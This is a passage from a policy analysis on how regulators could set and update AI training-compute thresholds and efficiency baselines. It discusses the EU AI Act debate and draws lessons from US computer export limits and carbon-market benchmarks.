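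The figures in the Commission's guidelines are easier to change. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can revise the figures by publishing new guidelines. Under the current ones, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. But only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company could still challenge a figure that departed too far from the Act's text.

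### Pressure to raise the number

The European debate began before the threshold applied to anyone. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August, when the duties for model providers were due to start. According to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), France made the request as part of its input on simplifying EU rules. In the same document, France also called for more support for European AI start-ups.

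The EU had not changed its threshold for "systemic" AI models by August. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. By then Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is dangerous. The Commission wanted to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

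An internal Commission note from February 2026 put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). An efficiency measure would fit most easily in those criteria. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged an update and developers were about to release many more models above the threshold.

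The EU then amended the AI Act for other reasons, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed several of the Act's duties but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 and marks no change to the article. Holistic AI's *Article 51* likewise describes the provision as unchanged since its adoption. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, and no revision of the threshold is known since then.

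| Rule | Who can change the figure | Grounds for a change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Secretary of Commerce | None specified | Revoked in January 2025 with the figure still at 10^26 |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware | 10^25, never revised |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Keeping the definitions at the frontier | 10^26, first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
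| US AI diffusion rule (2025) | Partly automatic | Progress in open-weight models | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |

Everyone in this debate could agree that the threshold was out of date, but for different reasons. France and Germany considered it too low because it would soon cover ordinary models made by European companies, while someone worried about efficient training would consider it too high.

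### What the Joint Research Centre study proposed

The most detailed advice on the EU threshold came from Erben and colleagues, outside experts working for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. They published their study in October 2025, a few weeks after the planned briefing. The recommendations are their own, not the Commission's.

They would use a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator could examine each one properly. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms make that increasingly difficult. Lowering the threshold as capabilities spread to models trained with less compute would be a last resort, since a lower threshold could cover many older systems.

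Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep the threshold current. The first is a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. A formula needs no committee, but it makes planning harder for developers and gives the leading company some control over the law. If that company announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and some rivals might no longer have to report. The formula also doesn't account for efficiency. A developer that matched the largest model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt.

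The second is a review at fixed intervals, which they suggest holding twice a year. The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, the capabilities of recent models and any evidence of better algorithms. The reviewers would also have to plan for growth in training compute, which has risen four- to fivefold a year for leading models. A threshold meant to cover the same number of models for six months must allow for compute to roughly double in that time. Developers also need warning, since a training run typically takes two to six months. The regulator could publish a range of likely future thresholds without committing to one.

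The third approach, which they tentatively prefer, is continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff. This body could respond to a sudden breakthrough and build up expertise between decisions, but developers would know less about what to expect. Developers could also time their disclosures to influence the body, a problem that affects all three approaches.

The study assumes that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, though it describes the measurements as very uncertain. Ho's later estimate suggests the opposite, with efficiency improving about tenfold a year and compute growing about fivefold. Erben and colleagues had noted that their approach could fail if efficiency grew faster than compute, or if developers kept improving the same base models through post-training that uses little compute.

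McCandlish's statement is a more serious problem for their advice. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in late 2025, the rule would have missed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, even though it was meant to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Erben and colleagues could not have known this, and the Commission could still have designated those models individually.

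Another of their proposals comes close to an efficiency baseline. To catch developers that under-report their compute, they suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared total. The regulator would need a reference curve like the one described in the second section, but the curve alone could not distinguish a developer that reports a fifth of its true compute from one that is five times as efficient. Somebody would have to inspect their records.

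Erben and colleagues also point out that testing efficiency at the frontier is too expensive for outside researchers, and ask whether the enforcement authorities could fund targeted experiments, like those in the sixth section that changed one component at a time. By that section's cost estimates, a regulator could afford such experiments at scales up to about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold.

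### Correcting the threshold one model at a time

The EU can already adjust for efficiency in individual cases. If a model below 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk. If a model above that threshold is weak, its provider can argue for an exemption when it notifies the Commission, and the provider's duties end once the Commission accepts its arguments.

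In the first section's example, with the EU's figure in place of 10^26, these powers would let the Commission include Birch, the efficient developer, and exclude a company like Cedar if its model were above the threshold. The Commission would only have to compare the finished model with the best ones on the market, without calculating an efficiency gain.

The weakness is that officials have to notice Birch. A developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, so officials would have to learn about its model from public tests, a tip or the independent experts who advise them, in most cases after release. The Commission's resources are also limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. A team of that size can investigate a few efficient developers but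 would struggle if most frontier models were below the threshold.

Individual decisions can also be inconsistent. Two officials may disagree about whether a model matches "the most advanced" ones, particularly if it is excellent at programming and mediocre at biology. A published baseline could help even without legal force. If the AI Office used a standard set of tests and a reference curve to decide which models to examine, developers would have some idea whether theirs would be chosen, and the Commission could defend its decisions more easily in court.

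### A waiting period for much stronger models

A measure is needed for more than reporting thresholds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

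The effect of such a rule depends more on the definition of "much stronger" than on the length of the wait. Suppose it meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, the interval in Anthropic's first safety policy. At the 50-fold annual growth assumed in the previous section, a developer would reach that point about every four months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between about half and 70% of the interval. If "much stronger" meant a tenfold increase, the developer would reach it about every seven months, and the wait would take up about 30–40%. (These figures ignore any slowing caused by the waits themselves.)

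Like the companies' growth triggers, the rule could work largely without a permanent reference method. But it would apply to models a company was using internally, before outsiders could test them. The developer would be the first to know whether its new model was much stronger, and would have a reason to describe it as a modest improvement. A dispute about the measurement could easily last longer than 90 days, so the law would have to specify whether the developer could use the model in the meantime.

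### Who could set a baseline

Five kinds of body could plausibly define an efficiency baseline and keep it up to date. The table gives a rough assessment of each.

| Body | Expertise | Speed | Independence from developers | Access to secret methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Growing, but few staff | Weeks to investigate, months to change a threshold | Good, but exposed to political pressure | Can demand it |
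| Scientific panel | High | Fast to advise, with no power to decide | Good | Through the regulator |
| Standards body | High, much of it from industry | Often years | Mixed | Voluntary |
| Benchmark consortium | High and practical | Up to twice a year | Weak | Voluntary |
| International agency | Would have to recruit it | Slow to create | Depends on its members | Depends on governments |

The regulator's main advantage is its power to obtain information from developers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No other body in the table could make an unwilling developer reveal how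 its recent models improved with scale, and a forecast of effective compute depends on that information.

The regulator is less well placed to choose the baseline alone. Its evaluation unit is small, and the French and German campaign shows how governments may pressure it on behalf of local companies. Such pressure is normal and at least visible when it targets a threshold, but it could have the same effect with far less attention if it targeted the choice of a tokenizer or learning rate.

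An independent panel could help with that, and the EU has one. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for people with experience in measuring compute, among other fields. It appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the call. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers and must publish declarations of their interests. Most work in academia, according to the Commission. Bengio is a member, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who co-wrote the proposal for tiers from 10^21 FLOP described in the third section.

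The panel already advises on which models pose systemic risk and helps develop methods for evaluating them, so work on a baseline would suit its role. A simple majority of its members can formally alert the AI Office to a model they suspect of posing such a risk, including one below the compute threshold. But the panel cannot question a developer directly. If at least a third of its members agree, it can ask the AI Office to request the information, and the Office can refuse. The experts also have other jobs and serve two-year terms. They could choose a reference recipe and review the results, but they would need someone else to tune and run the models.

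A benchmark consortium such as MLCommons has the engineers to do that work, but its members include companies that a threshold might cover, and those companies would want their own methods to look inefficient. Competitors might also face antitrust problems if they jointly set the terms of a law that limits them, which helps explain why Amodei asked for an exemption. These objections are weaker if the consortium only publishes code and runs the reference method, and has no say over the threshold or the choice of tests.

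Formal standards bodies have procedures for balancing interests, and regulators are used to citing their documents in law, but these bodies are probably too slow to maintain a reference method. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the delay was one reason the EU postponed those rules. A standards body would be better suited to the parts of a baseline that change least, such as how to count operations and what records a developer must keep.

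A workable arrangement would probably divide the work among four bodies. The panel could choose the reference recipe and the tests, and a contractor or consortium could run the recipe and publish its curve and code. The AI Office would then test developers' models against the curve confidentially. The Commission would still decide on the threshold, so a government that wanted a higher one would have to argue for it openly. The four bodies would have to coordinate, and any of them could delay an update. A fixed timetable would help, with the existing baseline staying in force until the new one was ready.

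An international agency could prevent the EU, California and New York from adopting incompatible baselines and assigning the same model different amounts of effective compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation of AI. Many of the leading developers are American, so an agency without US support could publish a common reference method, but would need those companies' voluntary cooperation, or the EU's power over its own market, to measure developers against it.

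## How other regulators have revised technical baselines

AI law has no example of a revised efficiency baseline, but regulators in other fields have long updated technical baselines. US export officials repeatedly raised their limits on powerful computers as chips improved, and climate regulators have set and tightened baselines for factories and carbon credits. All had to decide when a technology had become ordinary, usually under pressure from companies with money at stake.

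### Export limits on powerful computers

In the 1990s, US companies needed a license to export powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, which could use them to design weapons. The government rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes how the government sorted countries into four tiers. The government set no limit for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Most of the controversy was about tier 3, roughly 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel.

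| Date | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose to 85,000 at the very end of the Clinton administration (The Register, 2001) and to 190,000 under President Bush (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002). Over the six years it rose 27-fold. From August 2000 to January 2002 alone it rose almost sevenfold, or nearly fourfold a year, which is within the range of estimates for AI training efficiency in the fifth section.

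To justify an increase, officials looked for computers that would soon be too common for any export rule to keep out of other countries. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that fall, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. They also expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The government set the new limit just above that, at 28,000.

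A computer therefore counted as ordinary if the industry expected to sell it widely within about six months. Using forecasts keeps a limit from being out of date when it takes effect, but these forecasts came from companies that wanted to export more computers. The Bush administration used the same reasoning for the 2002 increase. According to IT World Canada, the administration told Congress that large numbers of powerful machines would reach the market within months, mainly ones that could hold 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

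Congress had tried to slow these changes. A law passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling computers above a certain level to tier 3 countries. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The president had to send Congress a report justifying any increase in that level, and the increase took effect only about six months later. The president sent reports in July 1999, February 2000 and August 2000, and the higher levels took effect in January 2000, August 2000 and February 2001.

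The licensing limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, in August 2000, because the wait didn't apply to it. During the next six months, a company selling a 25,000 MTOPS computer to China no longer automatically needed a license, but it still had to give notice, and an objection could force it to apply for a license. The delay was about as long as the period covered by the sales forecast, so Congress could also see whether the predicted machines had reached the market.

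Each report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found the reports from 2000 inadequate on all three. The August report mentioned 22 military applications, but the study behind it listed 172 that people had run on computers with speeds up to the new limit. Of those, 47 had run on computers between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one. The report didn't assess what would happen if China or Russia could run any of them. GAO's 2002 audit found that officials had again concentrated on availability.

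By then the measure itself had problems. A computer's MTOPS rating depended mostly on its processor's clock speed and ignored how fast it could retrieve data from memory. Officials, companies and academics who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Buyers could also connect uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" basis for licensing. A Commerce Department committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the problem of clusters.

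The U.S. government kept using MTOPS for another five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The rule carried out a December 2005 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls. In the meantime, the United States had raised the MTOPS threshold at least twice, which it could do alone, but it changed the unit only after other governments had agreed.

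The 2006 rule is a good precedent for rebasing because it introduced the new unit and new limits in that unit together. This avoids the mistake, described in the third section, of updating one without the other. (Today's chip export rules use another measure, which weights speed by bit length.) Later updates could still be slow. Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the president's report didn't go to Congress until February 2011, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. If AI training became ten times as efficient each year, a 14-month delay would leave a capability threshold almost 15 times too high.

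Officials also raised the export limits as computers improved, because they saw no point in restricting what everyone could buy, whereas a capability threshold would need to be lowered over time. Raising the limits was reasonable for a trade control, but it meant that they depended on what was widely available rather than on what was dangerous, which was GAO's main complaint about the reports. An AI regulator that used the same test for standard practice would still have to decide separately whether the capability behind the threshold had become less dangerous. It would also have less evidence of what was standard, since computer makers advertise the speed of their products and AI developers hide the efficiency of their methods.

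### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

The EU's emissions trading system requires factories and power plants to hold one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Many factories get some allowances free, so that production doesn't move to countries with weaker climate rules. How many they get free depends on a benchmark, which is roughly the emissions of an efficient plant per tonne of product. A factory that emits more than its benchmark must buy allowances for the difference, and one that emits less can sell its surplus.

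The EU set 54 benchmarks in 2011, mostly from the average of the most efficient tenth of plants making each product in 2007 and 2008. It now updates them every five years by formula. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) describes the latest update, for 2026 to 2030:

1. Find the average emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants in 2021 and 2022.
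2. Compare that average with the original benchmark and calculate the yearly rate of improvement over the 14 years between them.
3. Extend the same rate over 20 years, to 2027 and 2028.
4. If the total reduction is less than 6%, make it 6%, and if it is more than 50%, make it 50%.

The bounds in the last step are equivalent to 0.3% and 2.5% a year. For 2021 to 2025 they were 0.2% and 1.6%.

The table shows the formula applied to three benchmarks. The units are tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of product or, for heat, per terajoule.

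| | Grey cement clinker | Hot metal (molten iron) | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.766 | 1.328 | 62.3 |
| Best tenth in 2021–22 | 0.689 | 1.360 | 7.2 |
| Yearly improvement | 0.7% | −0.2% | 6.3% |
| Result without bounds | 0.656 | 1.374 | Below zero |
| Benchmark for 2026–30 | 0.656 | 1.248 | 31.2 |

The benchmark for cement clinker needed no correction. A plant that makes a million tonnes of clinker a year and is as efficient as the best tenth emits 689,000 tonnes of CO2 but receives at most 656,000 free allowances. Even efficient plants must therefore buy some allowances unless they keep improving.

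The bounds determined the other two benchmarks. The best producers of hot metal emitted slightly more per tonne than the original benchmark, so the formula alone would have raised it, but the lower bound forced a 6% cut. Emissions per unit of heat fell so quickly that extending the trend would have given a negative benchmark. The upper bound limited the cut to 50%, which left the benchmark more than four times as high as the best plants' emissions.

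An AI regulator could also limit how much its threshold can change in one revision. Suppose tests show a 20-fold efficiency gain in a year, but the rule allows at most a fivefold change. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 2 × 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^24. The limit protects developers if the tests were wrong, but if they were right, the threshold is four times too high until the next revision. Either could easily happen, given the wide range of estimates in the fifth section.

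The EU also has to decide how new technology should affect the benchmark. The hot-metal benchmark now covers steel made by direct reduction, which can be much cleaner than using a blast furnace, but the Commission leaves those plants out when it calculates the average of the best tenth. A steelmaker that switches can therefore get free allowances under the benchmark without making it stricter for everyone else. The AI equivalent would be to leave a new training method out of the reference until it had spread, while still measuring the efficiency gain from it.

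### How pressure changed the upper bound

The formula left officials few choices, but some were worth billions of euros. When the Commission presented draft benchmarks in May 2026, it said it was using the "legal flexibilities available". It kept counting emissions from electricity use in 14 product benchmarks, which made some of them higher. The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge* put the financial effect at about €4 billion over five years. Under the draft, free allowances would still have covered about 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* (2026).

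Industry wanted more than the draft offered. *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026), a response to the draft by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, praised the Commission for following the rules despite "continuous attacks". Makuch's *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (2026) reported that member states approved the benchmarks in June, but only after the Commission promised to review its method and offer more free allowances.

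The Commission adopted the benchmarks on 26 June and in July proposed softening those for heat and fuel, which factories use when no product benchmark applies. The proposal would change the maximum yearly reduction but leave the minimum reduction, the data and the rest of the method unchanged, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). In November, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal worth about 120 million extra allowances, or more than €10 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026). The deal also gives some sectors, such as ceramics, their own fuel benchmarks. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) attributes the revision to complaints from industry and member states about the lower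 benchmarks. Both sides still have to approve the deal formally.

Industry and governments got a looser rule without disputing any measurement, by changing the upper bound, which had always been a political choice. This is more open than quietly picking a weak reference, because the legislators had to propose an amendment and officials could estimate its cost.

This timetable would be a poor model for AI. Member states submitted their data by September 2024, the Commission adopted the benchmarks in June 2026, and they apply from January 2026 to the end of 2030. By the end of 2030, the newest data used to set them will be eight years old. At the maximum rate of 2.5% a year, a benchmark falls by only a fifth of its original value in eight years. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 6,500 over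 the same period.

The best-tenth test would also be hard to use for AI because there are so few leading developers. In an industry with 100 plants, the best tenth is ten plants, and their average reveals little about any one of them. With ten frontier developers, the best tenth is a single company. A reference based on that company's method would expose its trade secrets, and even if only its efficiency figure were published, competitors would learn how far behind they were.

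### A numerical test of common practice

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol, allowed projects in developing countries to earn carbon credits for reducing emissions. A project was supposed to earn credits only if it wouldn't have happened without them. If other companies were already doing the same thing, that suggested the project would have happened anyway.

UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015), a document from the UN climate body, turns that idea into a calculation. The developer first lists similar projects in the same country that are already operating and have between 50% and 150% of the proposed project's capacity. It removes any that are already in the crediting system or applying to join, because they may exist only thanks to the credits. The number left is *N*all, and the number of those that use a different technology is *N*diff. The share that use the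 proposed technology is

*F* = 1 − *N*diff / *N*all

The technology is common practice if *F* is greater than 0.2 and more than three projects already use it.

Suppose a company wants credits for an efficient cement kiln that will make a million tonnes a year. The country has 25 similar kilns that make between 500,000 and 1.5 million tonnes. Five are already credited projects, which leaves 20. If 15 of those use a different technology, then *F* = 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. The other five use the proposed technology, so both conditions are met and the kiln is common practice. If 17 used a different technology, *F* would be 0.15 and the kiln would not count as common practice.

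The definition of "different" is easier to dispute than the arithmetic. Two technologies can count as different if they use different fuels or raw materials, if they had different access to subsidies when the companies invested, or if their cost per unit of capacity differs by at least 20%. If two of the five kilns with the proposed technology in the example had cost 25% more, the developer could class them as different. That would raise *N*diff from 15 to 17, and the technology would no longer count as common practice.

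AI developers could use similar arguments. One developer's optimizer might differ from another's in a single setting, or two mixture-of-experts models might use different numbers of experts. If the regulator counted every variation as a separate method, no method would ever become standard practice. If it grouped all mixture-of-experts designs together, it could treat an early, inefficient version as equal to the newest one. Based on the experiments in the sixth section, a better test may be whether complete recipes need similar compute to reach the same performance.

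The thresholds would also need adjusting for a small industry. With eight frontier developers, a method would need only two users to pass the 20% test, but the other condition would require at least four, which is half the industry. With only three developers, a method could never count as common practice, even if all of them used it.

Removing projects that depend on credits has a parallel in AI training. If several developers train on one leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, their models may be very efficient even though the developers could not reproduce the leader's method. A regulator that counted these developers as independent users of the method would call it standard practice too soon. To avoid this, the regulator would first have to find out which developers had used distillation.

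Climate officials can count physical equipment such as kilns. Footnotes in the UNFCCC test refer project developers to government departments and industry associations for information on how far a technology has spread, and an inspector can visit a plant to see what it uses. A similar count of AI training methods would depend on AI developers' own disclosures. Published papers help, but a developer may publish a method years after adopting it, or never.

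### Baselines that must fall every year

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism. The UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, in force since May 2025, requires baselines to become stricter over time. A project earns credits for keeping emissions below its baseline, so a lower baseline means fewer credits.

Those who write the crediting rules for a type of project can derive the emissions baseline from the best available technology, the best-performing comparable activities, or actual or historical emissions. In most cases they must then adjust the baseline downward. If the result is not lower than a cautious estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, they must reduce it further.

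Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market* describes an initial cut to the baseline, for example to 10% below business-as-usual emissions, followed by a cut of at least 1% a year. Suppose a factory would normally emit 100,000 tonnes a year. With a 10% initial cut, its baseline starts at 90,000 tonnes. If a project reduces the factory's emissions to 60,000 tonnes, it earns 30,000 credits in the first year instead of 40,000. After ten annual cuts of 1%, the baseline is about 81,400 tonnes and the same project earns about 21,400 credits.

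Regulators can apply the yearly cut without measuring how fast technology is improving, but the number may have little to do with actual progress. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), written before the standard took effect, argued that 1% a year was too low to meet the mechanism's own climate goals. For AI, a default rate would have to be far higher, and a mistake would matter more. If a regulator assumed that efficiency doubled every year when it actually tripled, its threshold would be 2.25 times too high after two years and 7.6 times too high after five.

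The standard defines the best available technology as the one with the lowest emissions per unit of output among those that are economically feasible and available in the area, for example "off the shelf" or through a contract. By this test, a training method that only one company knows isn't available, however efficient it is. A secret method held by Birch, a hypothetical developer, would stay out of the reference until Birch published or licensed it, or others discovered it, so Birch's models would keep a high measured gain and remain above the threshold for longer.

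The standard also encourages officials to set common baselines for many projects, because a developer that sets its own can choose assumptions that earn it more credits. The same reasoning favors a shared AI baseline over each company's own measure of effective compute. But common rules take time to write. The mechanism's Supervisory Body approved the baseline standard at its 16th meeting and its first crediting method, for landfill gas, at its 19th, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body*.

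Governments also asked the Supervisory Body to avoid frequent major revisions to its rules, according to the UNFCCC. Investors in a landfill project need to know years in advance how many credits they will earn. AI developers need less notice because a training run usually takes a few months, though they may plan their data centers years ahead.

### Discretion or formula

| | US computer limits | EU free allowances | Common-practice test | Article 6.4 baselines |
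|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as ordinary | Computers expected to sell widely within six months | The reference is the best tenth of plants, not the ordinary plant | Over 20% of similar projects, and more than three | Depends on the approach chosen |
| Discretion | High | Low within the formula | Low for the numbers, higher for the definitions | Moderate |
| Interval | Irregular, from five months to several years | Five years | Each new project | Yearly cuts |
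| Main data | Manufacturers' ratings and forecasts | Emissions data from plants | Public records of similar projects | Project data and published sources |
| Most exposed to pressure | The limit itself | The bounds and exceptions | The definition of a different technology | The size of the yearly cut |

The US system was the only one that kept up with rapid technical change. The president could raise a limit within months and didn't have to follow a formula. But this freedom also let officials give industry's sales forecasts more weight than the security analysis Congress had requested. The increases had some basis. Foreign buyers could build powerful clusters from ordinary machines, so keeping the old limits would have burdened exporters without denying those buyers much.

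The EU's formula is better at limiting day-to-day discretion, and it can tighten a benchmark even when companies object. It worked because the data were good and the underlying changes were mostly slow, but it still needed bounds, exceptions and eventually an amendment. For AI, the more practical combination is probably a published formula for the efficiency gain, with updates at least once a year, and a separate political decision on the threshold. If a breakthrough came between updates, the regulator could revise early but should have to publish the measurements that justified it.

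The export system's six-month wait would be more useful for loosening a threshold than for tightening one. A delay would give outsiders time to object if a regulator proposed to loosen a threshold because a capability had become harmless, but it would leave dangerous models uncovered if the regulator proposed to tighten the threshold because training had become more efficient. Congress applied its wait to increases in the notification level, which always loosened the rule.

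### Getting developers to disclose

None of these regulators had to measure a quantity that was a trade secret and could change several-fold in a year. Customers could test a computer before buying it, and a factory's emissions depend on fuel and equipment that inspectors can examine. An AI training method consists of software and data, which a company can change without any visible sign.

EU carbon market regulators have an advantage over AI regulators because companies benefit from giving them data. A factory has to submit emissions data to apply for free allowances, so withholding it would cost the factory money. The European Commission also used default values where it had no better information. It says it assumed 40.5 tonnes of emissions per terajoule for heat that factories imported from an unknown or poorly defined source.

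An AI regulator could create a similar incentive by setting a high default gain. Suppose it assumes that every developer is ten times as efficient as the reference method unless the developer proves otherwise. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, any run above 10^25 FLOP of raw compute is covered by default. Cedar, which used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and baseline methods, would have an assumed effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It could get an exemption by showing the regulator its recipe, which contains nothing that competitors don't already know. Birch used the same raw compute with a method five times as efficient, so its effective compute was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have no reason to reveal its method, because it would still have to report.

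This reverses the incentive in the third section, where Birch did best if nobody measured its method. But Birch could still submit a badly tuned version and claim a gain of 3, which would lower its effective compute to 9 × 10^25. The regulator would have to run or closely inspect the recipe before granting an exemption. It would also have to update the default regularly, since developers may eventually become more than ten times as efficient as any fixed reference.

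## Rules that need no efficiency baseline

A regulator can avoid measuring efficiency by revising a raw compute threshold from time to time, tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, or replacing it with a trigger based on benchmark scores or a developer's spending. The table applies these rules to the three hypothetical developers from the first section. The benchmark row uses the score that baseline methods reach with 10^26 FLOP.

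| Rule | Alder (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, baseline methods) | Birch (3 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as efficient) | Cedar (3 × 10^25 FLOP, baseline methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold of 10^26 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Raw threshold lowered to 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A tenth of the largest known run (5 × 10^25) | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Benchmark score | Covered once tested | Covered once tested | Exempt |
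| Total spending | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| Effective compute of 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Alder's and Birch's models are about equally capable and Cedar's is much weaker, so a rule meant to apply above a certain level of capability should cover Alder and Birch and exempt Cedar. The benchmark rule does this as well as the baseline does, but it can't be applied until there is a model to test.

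### A raw threshold that officials revise

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good guide to risk, and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler partly agree. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which should only pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests should then determine which safety measures the developer must take, and the developer can drop any precaution the tests show to be unnecessary.

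Other laws work this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society. Users are easy to count, and the threshold excludes most small companies, though having many users doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

The reply is convincing for Cedar but not for Birch. The tests can correct the error if the threshold covers a weak model by mistake, but nobody runs them on a strong model that the threshold misses.

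Officials can reduce the second kind of error by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them. Heim and Koessler call this a "margin of safety" and warn that it is also the option most likely to burden developers of harmless models. Suppose the worrying level takes 10^26 FLOP to reach with ordinary methods. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover developers up to ten times as efficient, but would exempt one 20 times as efficient, who needs only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To choose the margin, officials therefore need a rough idea of how far ahead the most efficient developer might be, which is what a baseline measures.

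Officials can also add models one at a time, as the EU's law allows. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a model of biological sequences trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. An efficiency baseline for language models would probably not have singled out ESM3, because the concern is the kind of data it handles rather than how efficiently its developer trained it.

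### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A low threshold also means more work for the regulator. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. Their method has three steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They describe the weights as subjective.
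2. Assign part of it to training models for release, 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to research experiments and to running models.
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, about 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

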